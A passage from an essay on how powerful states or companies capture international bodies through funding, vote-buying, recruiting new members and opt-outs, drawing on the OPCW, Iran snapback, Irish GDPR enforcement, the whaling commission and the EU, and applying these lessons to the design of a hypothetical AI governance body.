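A patron can also try to remove the organization's head. José Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat, was the OPCW's first Director-General, and members had reappointed him in 2000 without opposition. Early in 2002 the United States decided he should be removed, accusing him of poor management and of acting without consulting members. Bustani believed the real reason was his effort to bring Iraq into the treaty. OPCW inspections there would have complicated the American case for war.

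The United States paid 22% of the budget, and the organisation was already so short of money that it had cut back inspections. In March the United States asked the Executive Council for a vote of no confidence in Bustani. The motion got 17 of the 28 votes it needed, with five against and 18 abstentions. The United States then called a special meeting of all members, and in April they dismissed him by 48 votes to seven, with 43 abstentions.

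The two meetings counted abstentions differently. In the Council, a motion needed the votes of two thirds of all 41 members, so each abstention helped Bustani. In the full meeting, it needed only two thirds of the votes for and against, so the United States didn't have to win over the 43 governments that abstained. The motion would have failed if 18 of them had voted against it. Many governments were probably more worried about losing American money than about Bustani's removal.

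In 2003 the tribunal of the International Labour Organization, which hears employment cases for many international bodies, ruled that Bustani's dismissal was unlawful. It awarded him his pay for the rest of his term and €50,000 in damages, but his successor had already taken over. Every later head of the organisation knew that they could be dismissed if they lost the support of its largest funder. Still, Bustani's removal doesn't prove that his successor took orders, and the American complaints about his management may have had some merit.

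### How the Iran sanctions came back

In 2015 Iran agreed to limit its nuclear programme in exchange for relief from UN sanctions. The United States and its European partners feared that Russia would veto any attempt to restore them. The Security Council resolution that endorsed the deal therefore included a procedure called snapback, which worked as follows:

1. A state that took part in the deal told the Council that Iran was significantly failing to keep its commitments.
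2. The Council then had 30 days to adopt a resolution keeping the sanctions lifted.
3. If it didn't, the old sanctions returned automatically.

A resolution to keep the sanctions lifted needed nine votes and no veto, so France, the United Kingdom or the United States could defeat it alone. Even if Russia and China had captured all ten elected members of the Council, one of those vetoes would still have brought the sanctions back. As with reverse consensus at the WTO, enforcement went ahead unless members agreed to stop it.

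France, Germany and the United Kingdom started the procedure on 28 August 2025. On 19 September only Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia voted for a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted, with nine members against and two abstaining, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*. The resolution had too little support to pass, so the Western members didn't need their vetoes. A week later Russia and China proposed a six-month extension of the deal, which failed by the same margin, according to Scoop's *UN Security Council Blocks China-Russia Resolution On Iran Sanctions* (2025). The sanctions returned on the night of 27 September.

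Russia and China say that the sanctions on Iran never legally returned. Russia argued that the three European governments had broken the Iran nuclear deal and skipped its procedure for settling disputes, according to UN News (2025). Both countries also say that the resolution behind the deal expired on 18 October 2025, ending the sanctions. The United Kingdom replied that the procedure required only a notification from a state taking part in the deal. The wording of the resolution supports the British position. The claim that a state loses its right to enforce a deal by breaking it is more serious, but no court has ruled on it.

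The United States had tried to use snapback in August 2020, arguing that the resolution still named it as a participant even though it had left the deal in 2018. Thirteen of the Council's 15 members disagreed, and the UN Secretary-General declined to restore the sanctions machinery while the question was open. In 2025 the UN's staff did treat the sanctions as restored, and Russia later called their position "erroneous and unlawful", according to the United Nations. Even an automatic trigger therefore depends on officials recognising that someone entitled to use it has done so.

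### What happened after the sanctions returned

The EU restored its own sanctions within days, so the trigger had some effect. The Security Council committee that supervises the UN sanctions did much less. It works by consensus, and China and Russia deny that it exists. In April 2026 they opposed updates to the list of sanctioned people and companies and rejected the candidates for the committee's panel of experts, according to Security Council Report's *June 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026). In September they vetoed an extension of the panel's mandate, as Anadolu Agency's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* reports. The committee also had no chair, according to The National's *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee* (2026).

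The dispute spread to committees that had nothing to do with Iran. Security Council Report's *July 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) explains that members treat the list of committee chairs as a package, so a disagreement over one can hold up all of them. By August the Council had gone eight months without agreeing on any chairs, and its president was handling only the most urgent tasks. An analyst quoted in Massoud's *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight-month deadlock* (2026) described the deadlock as Russian retaliation for the return of the sanctions.

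Security Council Report discusses letting a deputy who remains on the Council take over when members can't agree on a chair, or filling the posts by rotation or a random draw. An AI body with a similar trigger would need such rules from the start. Without them, it might restore a cap on a developer's training runs but have no inspectors to check compliance, much as the WTO ran out of judges. It would also have to pause the disputed run during the 30 days, so that the developer couldn't finish it before the cap returned.

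### When independent staff or automatic triggers are wrong

Critics object that such arrangements let officials, or a few states, impose serious consequences on a government that did not consent to the particular decision. Those officials or states can also be wrong. After an attack on the Syrian town of Douma in 2018, two OPCW inspectors disputed the organisation's conclusion that somebody had probably used chlorine. The OPCW rejected their criticism, and its investigators later blamed the Syrian air force. Whoever was right, governments that trusted the two inspectors could not reopen the question by a vote.

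The objection about consent has some merit, but voting doesn't reliably win cooperation either. Iran cancelled an arrangement for restoring inspections after the Board's vote in November 2025. The objection about mistakes matters more, though how much depends on the staff's powers. A mistaken inspection might take up a week of a company's time and perhaps expose a trade secret, but a mistaken order to stop a training run could cost it billions. It makes sense to let staff find facts without a vote, as both agencies do, but to require a vote before the body imposes a lasting penalty.

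An expiry date can make a strong enforcement power more acceptable. Russia and China probably accepted snapback in 2015 partly because it would lapse after ten years. But the date also encouraged all sides to plan around it. The Europeans triggered snapback seven weeks before it was due to lapse, after Iran hadn't met their conditions for an extension. For AI inspections, a shorter limit on each inspection order might work better. Inspectors could enter at once but would have to leave after 14 days unless members voted to let them stay. A patron could try to influence that vote, but only after the inspectors had seen the site.

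Members can also review a decision after the staff have made it. Requiring a three-quarters vote to overturn it protects well against a patron, but makes an honest mistake harder to correct. A lower threshold might be safe if the body published the evidence before the vote, since a captured government would have to explain why it had rejected a convincing case.

Staff need protection from the members as well. The IAEA's Statute forbids the Director General to take instructions from outside the agency, and members promise not to seek to influence him. But he serves for four years at a time and needs the Board's support to stay on. He may also want another job. Argentina nominated Grossi for UN Secretary-General in 2025, and any permanent member of the Security Council could have vetoed him. His reports on Iran show no obvious sign that these pressures influenced him, but an AI body could reduce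 the temptation to please members by giving its head a single long term. Members of the European Central Bank's executive board serve for eight years and can't be reappointed, and only a court can remove them. A court ruling before Bustani's dismissal took effect might have kept him in office.

Fixed dues are safer than voluntary gifts, which donors can withdraw without breaking a rule. But a member that pays a quarter of the total could still do serious damage by withholding its dues. Capping each member's share at 10% and adopting the IAEA's two-year limit on arrears would keep any voting member from withholding more than about a fifth of a year's budget, which a reserve of that size could cover. Smaller members would have to pay more, and some might refuse. The body should also keep last year's budget in force when members can't agree on a new one. Otherwise, a patron with a third of the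 votes could cut off funding by blocking the budget, even while paying its own dues.

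## Opt-outs, and decisions left to one country

A body can exempt a reluctant government from a decision instead of making concessions to win its consent. The other members can then act even if a captured government refuses. But to escape some AI rules, such as a cap on training, a captured government's patron may need only one country where the rule doesn't apply.

### How governments stay outside a decision

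Some treaties give members a deadline for objecting to a new rule. When the World Health Organization's members change the International Health Regulations, which cover outbreak reporting, the changes bind every country that doesn't reject them in time. The United States rejected the 2024 changes in July 2025, a day before the deadline, and they took effect for most other countries that September. Whaling states have used a similar right to object.

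A government can also make a reservation when it joins a treaty, excluding or changing a provision as it applies to itself. The Chemical Weapons Convention forbids reservations to its main articles, but a US law has part of the same effect by letting the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds. A treaty's ban on opt-outs may therefore not be enough to prevent them.

In foreign policy, the EU has a procedure called constructive abstention. A government that abstains and makes a formal declaration doesn't have to apply the decision, but it accepts that the decision commits the EU and must not obstruct it. The decision fails if the states that abstain this way make up at least a third of the member states (nine or more) and at least a third of the EU's population.

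Duval describes this as a kind of "super-qualified majority", because a decision can pass if the governments that disagree with it abstain, though any of them can still vote against it and stop it. Cyprus abstained in 2008 when the EU set up a mission in Kosovo, and Austria, Ireland and Malta did so in 2022 when it began paying for weapons for Ukraine. In December 2023 Orbán got a similar result by leaving the room while the other leaders agreed to open membership talks with Ukraine. A captured government could offer its patron the same compromise. A patron that only wants to prevent a show of unity might accept it, but one that wants a training run to finish would insist on a veto.

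Constructive abstention can also improve decisions when nobody is captured. Under consensus, a government with mild doubts about an inspection must either block it or keep quiet. It may reason that its objection changes the outcome only if none of the other 19 governments object, which suggests that they have seen better evidence. If every government reasons this way, a bad proposal can pass even though many have doubts. Bouton and two other economists showed that blocking a proposal when enough members abstain largely solves this problem, while every member keeps its veto. Their laboratory experiments supported the theory. If the threshold were one third, seven doubtful governments in the 20-member body could abstain and stop an inspection that none of them wanted to veto alone.

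Enhanced cooperation does more to weaken a blocking member, because it lets at least nine EU states adopt a measure among themselves when the whole membership can't agree. Outside foreign policy, a qualified majority can authorise the group, so one objector can't forbid it. The group must respect the rights of non-participating states and let them join at any time, as the European Parliament's *Enhanced cooperation on the establishment of a Loan for Ukraine* sets out. Governments have used the procedure for divorce law and to create a European public prosecutor, according to Agence Europe. In 2011 Spain and Italy refused to accept an EU patent system that gave priority to English, French and German. The other 25 states went ahead without them, and in 2013 the EU's Court of Justice rejected the complaint that this had unlawfully bypassed their veto.

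If the 20-member body let any seven members go ahead in this way, a patron would have to keep 14 governments out to stop a measure. That would cost $525 million at the prices used earlier, compared with $5 million under unanimity. But this protection works only if the smaller group can act with its own money and powers. Hungary had opted out of the loan to Ukraine but could still block it, because the guarantee came from the common budget.

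### When one country outside the rule is enough

Some rules do good roughly in proportion to the number of countries that apply them. If 19 of 20 equally large countries require chatbots to tell users that they are machines, about 95% of people benefit. In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer described a different case, a low-lying island where each citizen builds a stretch of the sea wall. The sea comes in over the lowest stretch, however high the others are. A cap on dangerous training runs resembles the sea wall, because people anywhere can misuse a model trained in one country.

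Suppose 14 of the body's 20 members adopt a rule that requires a permit for any very large training run, and the rule lets members opt out. A developer knows that it won't get a permit, and it expects its new model to earn $10 billion. To block the rule, it would have had to capture seven governments, at a total cost of $140 million. Instead, it finds a member that has a large new data centre and can be captured for $20 million, and promises it that much in computing capacity if it opts out. Moving the run there costs another $1 billion in rent and delay, but the researchers can control it from their own offices. A few months later the model is finished, and customers in the other 19 countries can use it over the internet, even though their governments have all applied the rule faithfully.

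The developer gets what a veto would have given it, even though the body decides by qualified majority. If each of the 20 members has a 5% chance of being captured, as before, the chance that at least one opts out is 64%, the same as the chance of a veto under unanimity. The captured government can also defend an opt-out more easily than a veto, since it can say that it hasn't stopped anyone else from following the rule.

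This calculation exaggerates the danger in one way, because most countries couldn't supply the tens of thousands of advanced chips and the city-sized amount of electricity that the largest training runs need. If only five members could host such a run, the chance that at least one of them opts out falls to 23%, and opt-outs by the other 15 do little harm. But the number of possible hosts will grow as countries build data centres and as better algorithms make smaller runs dangerous.

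AI decisions therefore differ a good deal in how well they can bear opt-outs.

| Decision | What happens if one member opts out | Can it bear opt-outs? |
|---|---|---|
| Labels on AI-made images | That country's own citizens lose most of the benefit | Yes |
| A shared research centre | The other members pay slightly more | Yes |
| Tests before a model goes on sale | Other members can still keep an untested model off their markets | Mostly, if the danger comes from use and not from training |
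| Reports of serious incidents | Other members miss warnings from that country | Only from members with little AI development |
| Protection of model weights (a model's trained parameters) from theft | A thief can steal a copy there and use it anywhere | No |
| A ban on publishing a dangerous model's weights | One publication reaches every country | No |
| Caps on training, and inspections to check them | Developers can move their runs there | No, if the member could host a large run |

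A ban on opt-outs has a drawback too, because a government that can't opt out may refuse to join. Its data centres would be just as dangerous outside the body, and the inspectors would know less about them. One compromise is to copy the duty not to obstruct from constructive abstention. A government could then decline to fund inspections or send experts to them, but it couldn't host a run that the rule forbids. The body could also let members opt out of the cap itself, but only while their data centres are too small for a run above it. Each opt-out would end automatically, without a vote, when the member built a data centre large enough for such a run.

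### Ireland and the technology companies

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, the regulator in the country where a company has its main EU office leads cross-border cases on behalf of the others. This spares the company from dealing with 27 regulators. Google, Meta, Apple, TikTok and Microsoft have headquarters in Ireland, so the Irish Data Protection Commission leads on complaints against them (The Irish Times, *Three-quarters of Irish data watchdog's data privacy decisions since 2018 overruled*, 2023).

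Ireland also relies on a few such companies for much of its tax. *Corporation Tax* (2026), by Revenue, the Irish tax authority, puts corporation tax at €32.9 billion in 2025, almost a third of all tax, excluding one-off receipts from an EU court ruling. Foreign-owned multinationals paid 87% of it. Companies' tax bills are confidential, but Cronin's *More concentration, more risk* (2026), written for Ireland's budget watchdog, estimates that three corporate groups paid 46% of corporation tax in 2024. Two of them were technology companies, which together paid almost 40%. The Irish Times' *US firms Apple, Microsoft and Eli Lilly paid almost 50%* (2026) names the three.

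The three largest payers still accounted for about 43% of Ireland's corporation tax in 2025, according to *Fiscal warning* (Turner, 2026). The watchdog estimates that Ireland would run a deficit of almost €11 billion in 2026 without the corporation tax that its domestic economy can't explain. Cronin lists tighter regulation of the technology industry among the risks to this revenue.

Ireland's Data Protection Commission is legally independent, but the government appoints its commissioners and the state funds it. Its fines go to the Irish treasury once the courts confirm them, which may give Ireland some reason to be strict, but the sums are small compared with the country's corporation tax revenue. The fines it imposed from May 2018 to the end of 2025 came to €4.04 billion, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026). That is about an eighth of a single year's corporation tax.

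Critics say Ireland has been slow and lenient. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, reported in 2023 that the regulator had finished only eight large investigations in almost five years. *Ireland remains ‘enforcement bottleneck’ for GDPR*, in Irish Legal News, reports that other regulators had imposed tougher sanctions in 75% of Ireland's decisions in such EU cases. The Council also found that Ireland used "amicable resolution", rather than its enforcement powers, to settle 83% of the cross-border complaints it concluded.

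More criticism followed when the government appointed Niamh Sweeney, who had worked for Meta and the payments company Stripe, as a commissioner in 2025. EDRi's *Concerns Regarding the Independence of the Irish Data Protection Commission* (2025), a letter from civil society organisations, argued that her close ties to an industry under investigation would deepen distrust. Bracy's *New Irish Data Protection Commissioner Niamh Sweeney addresses scrutiny over her appointment* (2026) reports that the questions continued at a privacy conference the next year.

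In reply, a letter in The Irish Times, *Data Protection Commission* (2022), said that fellow regulators had approved Ireland's work in more than 90% of cases, and that the European Commission had monitored the Irish regulator and found no problems. The 90% and the critics' 75% can both be right, because most cases are routine and the critics counted the large ones. Large cases are the better test of capture, since a company has little reason to use its influence over a routine complaint.

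Even in those cases, it is hard to show that tax made Ireland lenient. A small regulator whose opponents can afford years of litigation would be slow and cautious anyway. The largest Irish fines went to Meta and TikTok, neither of which is among the three biggest taxpayers, and this loosely fits the tax explanation. But Luxembourg, which has also used low taxes to attract multinationals, fined Amazon €746 million in 2021.

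### How other regulators can overrule Ireland

Under the GDPR, the lead regulator has to send a draft decision to the other regulators concerned, and any of them can make a reasoned objection. If the lead regulator doesn't accept the objection, the case goes to the European Data Protection Board, where each member state's regulator has one vote. The Board's ruling binds the lead regulator and needs the support of two thirds of the Board's members (European Data Protection Board, *Décision contraignante n° 01/2021*, 2021). That is 18 of 27, so ten regulators could block a ruling. If the Board hasn't ruled within two months, a simple majority is enough, and regulators who want to protect a company then need 14 votes to block a ruling instead of ten.

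The WhatsApp case shows how the procedure works. In December 2018, Ireland began investigating whether WhatsApp, which Meta owns, had told people clearly enough how it used their data. Its draft decision two years later proposed a fine of €30–50 million, according to BIIA's *Ireland fines WhatsApp 225 million euros after EDPB intervenes*. Eight regulators objected. According to the Data Protection Commission's *Decision concerning WhatsApp Ireland Ltd*, Ireland referred the dispute to the Board on 3 June 2021, and the Board ruled on 28 July that Ireland had to raise the fine. Ireland then fined WhatsApp €225 million.

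In 2023 the Board went further and made Ireland fine Meta €1.2 billion for sending Europeans' data to the United States. Ireland had wanted to order a stop to the transfers without a fine. More recent cases have caused less conflict. In 2024 no other regulator objected to Ireland's €310 million fine on LinkedIn, which belongs to Microsoft, one of the largest Irish taxpayers. In 2025 the other regulators agreed to its €530 million fine on TikTok for transferring data to China. Ireland may have become stricter because it expected the Board to overrule a lenient draft. If so, the right to object influences decisions even in cases that never lead to a dispute.

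Delay is harder to correct, because the other regulators can't object until there is a draft. In an emergency, a regulator can act within its own territory for up to three months, as Norway did against Meta in 2023, and then ask the Board for an urgent ruling. New EU rules with deadlines for investigations will apply 15 months after they enter into force, according to IAPP's *Ireland's DPC commissioner says long-term effects of cross-border enforcement harmonization uncertain*. Court cases can take even longer. In February 2026, more than seven years after the investigation of WhatsApp began, the EU's Court of Justice decided only that the company may challenge the Board's ruling directly, and sent the case back to a lower court to decide whether the ruling was right (Court of Justice of the European Union's *GDPR* (2026)).

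The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission, rather than any one member state, exclusive power to supervise the developers of general-purpose models, so a developer can't gain a friendlier supervisor by moving its office to Dublin. The Commission also doesn't depend on one company's taxes, as a small state might. But it negotiates trade for the whole EU, so a country as large as the United States could still pressure it on a developer's behalf by threatening tariffs.

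A global AI body could let each developer's home government lead, because that government has the legal powers and often the experts. In the 20-member body, a developer would then need to capture only its home government, at a cost of perhaps $80 million. If the other members could overrule the lead with 14 votes, the developer would also need six of them to refuse, which would raise the cost to $185 million. The body would also need to set the home government a short deadline. Ireland took two years to produce its draft on WhatsApp, and a training run could be over long before that. If the home government hadn't reported within, say, 30 days, the body's own inspectors could take over the case.

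### Nauru's deadline for seabed mining

A single member can also impose a deadline on all the others. Under a 1994 agreement, a state that sponsors a mining company can require the International Seabed Authority to finish its mining regulations within two years. If the Authority misses the deadline, it has to consider the company's application anyway. Nauru, a Pacific island state of about 12,000 people, made this request in 2021 as the sponsor of Nauru Ocean Resources Inc. (NORI), a subsidiary of the Canadian firm The Metals Company.

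Nauru looks more like a willing partner than a captured member. It stood to earn money from mining, has few other sources of income, and has defended the project openly. But the Authority has more than 170 members, and a company that needs only one of them can look for a government that already agrees with it rather than persuade one that doesn't. Adding members to a body therefore makes it easier to find a willing sponsor, even though it also makes a majority harder to buy.

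The deadline passed on 9 July 2023 without any regulations. Later that month the Authority's council set a new target of 2025, which its chairman called "indicative"; the Authority still had to consider applications, but it did not have to grant them (TRENDS MENA). The Authority missed that target too. By the end of July 2026 members were still negotiating the text, and 46 countries wanted a ban or a pause on mining, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026). Nauru's request put mining at the top of the Authority's agenda, but it may also have helped opponents organise.

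The Metals Company then turned to the United States, which never joined the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, the treaty that created the Authority. In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up mining permits for international waters. Mongabay's *UN regulator delays deep sea mining rules but extends criticized exploration contract* (2026) reports that the company applied through its American subsidiary for many of the areas that its contracts with the Authority cover. The Authority opened an inquiry into whether the company was breaking those contracts.

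NORI and a Tonga-sponsored sister company responded by suing the Authority. They were the first companies to sue it in the law of the sea tribunal's special seabed chamber, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Institutional Discretion, Due Process and the Common Heritage of Humankind* (2026). On 18 July 2026 the chamber told the Authority to explain its procedure to them, but did not decide who was right. Days later the council extended NORI's exploration contract by five years, which Nauru welcomed (PINA). Many governments said the extension didn't prejudge the inquiry. Greenpeace argued that the company had used data gathered under its contracts with the Authority to support its American application.

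The United States said in July that it hadn't approved any applications. In November The Metals Company expected a decision by mid-December, according to Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026). If the United States grants the permit, one country outside the rules will have made years of negotiation among the others much less useful. Mathlouthi (2026), in *The plume carries no flag*, points out that the cloud of sediment from mining spreads beyond the licensed area. He argues that customary law still obliges the United States to prevent pollution, and that acting alone concentrates the legal responsibility on it. That responsibility might help after the damage, if a court had jurisdiction, but it wouldn't stop the mining.

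An AI body could have the same trouble if one member could demand rules for a new kind of training run within two years, and the body had to consider permit applications after that deadline even if the rules weren't ready. A patron who won over one government could then make the other 19 choose between hurried rules and none. The body could keep the deadline, which may speed up slow negotiations, but bar runs of that kind until the members have adopted the rules.

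## Rules on joining, suspending and leaving

The calculations so far have kept the AI body at 20 members. If any state can join, a patron may not need to win over existing members, because it can bring in dependent states that will vote with it from their first meeting.

### What a new member is worth

Suppose the 20-member body decides by a two-thirds majority, and no member wants what the patron wants. The patron persuades four friendly states to join, and later another six. The costs below use the same prices as before and cover only the existing members that the patron still has to capture.

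| Friendly new members | Total members | Votes needed | Existing members needed to block | Existing members needed to force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 14 | Seven, $140 million | 14, $525 million |
| Four | 24 | 16 | Five, $75 million | 12, $390 million |
| Ten | 30 | 20 | One, $5 million | Ten, $275 million |

With an 11th friendly newcomer, the patron could block any decision without capturing any existing members. If each newcomer cost $5 million, as much as the cheapest existing member, ten would add $50 million to the total cost. Blocking a decision would then cost $55 million and forcing one through would cost $325 million, both well below the original costs.

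Newcomers help a patron more with blocking a decision than with forcing one through. Under a two-thirds rule, each no vote cancels two yes votes. Switching a member from no to yes adds a yes vote and removes a no vote, so it is worth three newcomers who vote yes, but switching a member from yes to no is worth only one and a half newcomers who vote no. Dippel (2015), in *Foreign aid and voting in international organizations*, derives the general rule that a switch to yes is worth 1/(1 − k) newcomers, where k is the share of votes needed. Under a three-quarters rule, a switch to yes is therefore worth four newcomers.

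If a rival also recruits, deadlock becomes more likely. If each side brought in ten states, the body would have 40 members and need 27 votes to pass a decision. The patron could block a decision with four of the original members but would need 17 of them to force one.

### How both sides filled the whaling commission

This kind of recruitment has gone on at the International Whaling Commission (IWC) for almost 50 years. Under its founding treaty, any government can join by writing to the US government, which keeps the treaty documents, and each member has one vote. Most decisions need a simple majority, but catch limits, bans and sanctuaries need three quarters of the members voting, according to the Centre for International Law's *International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling* (1946).

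Opponents of whaling recruited first. The commission's outgoing secretary recalled in The Christian Science Monitor's *Money, influence and the future of the world's whales* that membership grew from 17 in 1978 to almost 40 in 1982. Some of the new members, such as Switzerland, had no coast. In 1982 the members voted for a ban on commercial whaling by 25 to seven, with five abstentions. Whaling states could have blocked the ban by recruiting two more members to vote against it. The opponents' recruitment was a deliberate effort to change the majority, but it was probably not capture, because many of the new members were rich countries whose voters disliked whaling.

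Lifting the ban also takes three quarters of the votes, so the same threshold protected the ban once it was in place. Joji Morishita, a Japanese spokesman, told The Christian Science Monitor in 2000 that Japan could either bring in new countries or persuade the ban's supporters to change their minds, and that persuasion was very difficult. According to Dippel, membership rose from 40 in 1991 to 70 in 2006. By 2005 the pro-whaling side included 25 countries that received aid, among them landlocked Mongolia. Meanwhile, European states were joining the anti-whaling side.

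In 2006 pro-whaling members of the International Whaling Commission passed a non-binding declaration by 33 votes to 32, with one abstention. It called the ban on commercial whaling temporary and warned that the commission would collapse unless whaling resumed, IISD reported. The Independent attributed the win to a ten-year Japanese campaign of aid to small African and Caribbean countries. Morishita called the vote a victory but acknowledged that it didn't restore commercial whaling, according to the Government of Saint Lucia's *Sustainable Use Countries Score Major Victory at IWC*.

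Lifting the ban would have needed 49 of those 65 votes. Japan could have reached that number by winning over 16 opponents or by recruiting another 63 friendly states, about half of all the countries that had not joined. Blocking new protection was far easier because it took little more than a quarter of the votes. The three-quarters rule protected the ban well, but it also let a modest number of recruits help defeat proposed sanctuaries in the South Pacific and South Atlantic.

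### Did aid buy the whaling votes?

The most specific accusation came from Atherton Martin, Dominica's agriculture and fisheries minister, who resigned in 2000 after his country helped to defeat a whale sanctuary in the South Pacific. He said the government had decided to abstain, but the prime minister gave way after Japan threatened to withdraw money for two fish-processing plants. He also said Japan was paying Dominica's membership dues. Dominica's commissioner replied that the vote was a matter of principle, and Morishita pointed out that Japan gave aid to about 150 countries, most of which had never joined the commission, as The Christian Science Monitor reports.

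If Martin was right, this fits the definition of capture almost exactly, because the government had already reached its own judgement. But the evidence is one minister's account. The sanctuary proposal failed despite winning 18 votes to 11. It would have passed if all six Caribbean opponents had abstained, but not if only Dominica had.

Dippel looked for the same pattern across many countries, using votes from 1991 to 2006. He compared the aid each country received before and after it joined Japan's side. He also compared Japan's aid with that of the United States, the United Kingdom and France, which nearly always voted against Japan. A hurricane, for example, should raise aid from all four donors, while a reward for a whaling vote should raise only Japan's.

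Japanese aid rose by about $9 a person in the first year after a country joined the pro-whaling side. By the second year the increase had reached $18 a person, and it stayed there. For Dominica, with about 70,000 people, an $18 increase would be roughly $1.3 million a year. The rise came only after countries had changed sides, so Japan seems to have relied on the promise of later aid.

Aid from the three anti-whaling donors fell by similar amounts, but much of the decline had begun three or four years before countries joined Japan's side. Dippel found some evidence that these donors punished pro-whaling votes. He also suggests that countries already losing Western aid may have been more willing to join Japan. The threat of further cuts would have mattered less to them because they had less aid left to lose.

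Two earlier studies linked Japanese aid to whaling votes. Miller and Dolsak (2007) covered 26 developing countries from 1999 to 2004, and Strand and Tuman (2009) covered very small states in Latin America and the Caribbean. Dippel objects that both looked only at Japan's aid and only at existing members, which leaves out the reward for joining. When he reran their analyses comparing each country with itself over time, neither result held up. The older methods couldn't rule out that a country with long-standing ties to Japan may have received more aid and voted with Japan without selling its vote.

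Dippel's estimates depend heavily on a few Caribbean islands, and governments chose when to join. His findings are therefore less secure than those of the study on Security Council seats, where rotation largely determined when governments served. Unlike that study, however, his has evidence on how the paid governments voted.

### Objecting and leaving

The whaling treaty also lets a government opt out of a new rule by objecting within 90 days. One objection gives the other members at least another 90 days to object. Norway objected to the ban and still hunts commercially. Japan objected too, but withdrew its objection in the 1980s after the United States threatened its access to American fishing grounds. It couldn't object again, so it hunted under research permits, which each government issues to its own citizens.

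Iceland left the International Whaling Commission in 1992 and rejoined in 2002 with a reservation to the ban on commercial whaling. Members accepted the reservation by 19 votes to 18, which gave Iceland an opt-out it had failed to claim by the original deadline. An AI body could prevent this by readmitting former members only on the terms that applied to them when they left.

A member that wants to leave the International Whaling Commission on 30 June has to give notice by 1 January. Japan announced its withdrawal on 26 December 2018, after losing the vote on commercial whaling that autumn, and left the following June. Its former allies have continued without it. The commission had 89 members when its latest meeting closed in October 2026. Antigua and Barbuda had proposed a resolution that offered a path back to commercial whaling, but Grenada withdrew it on the last day (Alberts, 2026, *International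 Whaling Commission rejects push to revive commercial whaling*). A proposal for a South Atlantic sanctuary again fell short of the three-quarters majority it needed (Eternod, 2026, *Conférence internationale sur la chasse à la baleine*). Antigua and Barbuda and its allies also tried to block the budget and failed (OceanCare, *IWC70*).

These governments may believe in whaling, since they still support it seven years after Japan left. But Japan could reward their votes without holding a seat, so their continued support doesn't prove that they believe in it.

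### The standards vote on Microsoft's file format

Companies can recruit members too. In 2007 Microsoft wanted the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) to approve OOXML, the format of Word and Excel files. Each country's standards body had a vote, and many chose how to vote in committees that companies could join.

In Sweden, 23 new members joined the national committee, some as late as the day before it voted in favour of Microsoft's OOXML format. The standards body then annulled the vote and abstained, according to BetaNews' *Swedish Standards Vote on OOXML Declared Invalid, SIS to Abstain* (2007). Microsoft blamed an employee who had offered partner companies help with the cost of joining. EDRi's *Reactions on the ISO voting procedures* (2007) describes Microsoft's partners also joining late in Switzerland, which voted for the format. Sweden's abstention probably still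 helped Microsoft. ISO counted only votes for and against, so an opponent's abstention helped Microsoft two thirds as much as its switching to a yes vote would have.

National bodies also rushed to join the international committee. *OOXML Payback Time as Global Standards Work in SC 34* (Updegrove, 2007) counts 23 new members and 11 countries that took up full voting rights. Almost all the newcomers supported the format, while most long-standing members opposed it. A Microsoft executive compared the company's recruitment to a voter registration drive. The comparison has some merit, because companies that use a format have a legitimate interest in it, but it doesn't explain why so many joined in the last few weeks.

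The format still failed in September 2007, when it won 17 of the 32 full members' votes but needed two thirds. It passed in 2008 by 24 votes to eight, with nine abstentions (Mara, 2008, *Office Open XML officially approved as international standard*). Several long-standing opponents had switched sides after changes to the text. The 11 latecomers could have decided the 2008 result only if at least nine of them voted in favour and none against. Venezuela, one of the 11, later appealed against the approval, so the latecomers probably didn't decide it.

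The newcomers may have done more damage afterwards. The committee needed half of its full members to return a ballot, and many of the newcomers did not vote. By the end of September, only seven of 38 members had responded to the latest ballots. A reader of Updegrove's blog replied that two of the three failed ballots would have had too few responses under the old membership too. Still, members who join for a single vote can leave a body with a quorum unable to act. ISO can demote members that persistently fail to vote, and an AI body could do the same.

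### Why the EU couldn't suspend Poland or Hungary

Removing a captured member is usually harder than admitting one. Article 7 of the Treaty on European Union allows the EU to suspend a member's votes for a serious and persistent breach of its basic values, such as the rule of law. The other members' leaders must first agree unanimously that the breach exists. Governments can then suspend the member's rights by a qualified majority.

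The European Commission began proceedings against Poland in December 2017, mainly over political control of the courts, and the European Parliament did so against Hungary in September 2018. Each government promised to veto a finding against the other. Neither country lost its vote. The Commission closed Poland's case in 2024, after voters replaced the government. By then, Slovakia's prime minister, Robert Fico, had promised to protect Hungary.

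The Polish and Hungarian governments were allies rather than captured members, but a patron could exploit the same weakness. In the 20-member body, it could protect its two cheapest members from suspension for $15 million, because each would veto action against the other. If suspension needed two thirds of the other 19 members, or 13 votes, the patron would have to pay seven more members to withhold their votes to protect one captured member, at a total cost of $180 million. Some lawyers proposed combining the Polish and Hungarian cases so that neither government could vote on the other. Barring every member under investigation from voting on suspensions would have that effect, though a patron might then start groundless investigations to remove voters.

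### The money withheld from Hungary

The EU had more success with a regulation on funding, adopted in 2020. It lets governments withhold EU funds by a qualified majority if breaches of the rule of law put the budget at risk. Poland and Hungary didn't have the votes to stop the regulation, so they blocked the EU's seven-year budget and its pandemic recovery fund, which needed unanimity. They gave way only after the other leaders agreed that the Commission would wait for a court ruling before using the new power.

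In December 2022, EU governments withheld about €6.3 billion from Hungary over corruption risks in public contracts, down from the €7.5 billion the Commission had proposed. In the same week, Hungary dropped its vetoes on an €18 billion loan to Ukraine and on a minimum corporate tax. Hungary couldn't veto the penalty, but it apparently used its vetoes on other decisions to get the penalty reduced.

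The results were mixed. Hungary set up an anti-corruption authority, but the Commission thought the reforms inadequate, and Hungary permanently lost about €1 billion at the end of 2024. It kept its vote and continued to use vetoes to get concessions. In 2024 it also borrowed €1 billion from Chinese banks. The loan may have had several purposes, but losing money from its partners gives a member more reason to accept it from a patron. But recovering the EU funds was one of Péter Magyar's main promises in the campaign that defeated Orbán in 2026, so the penalty probably did more to change Hungary's government than to change its policy under Orbán.

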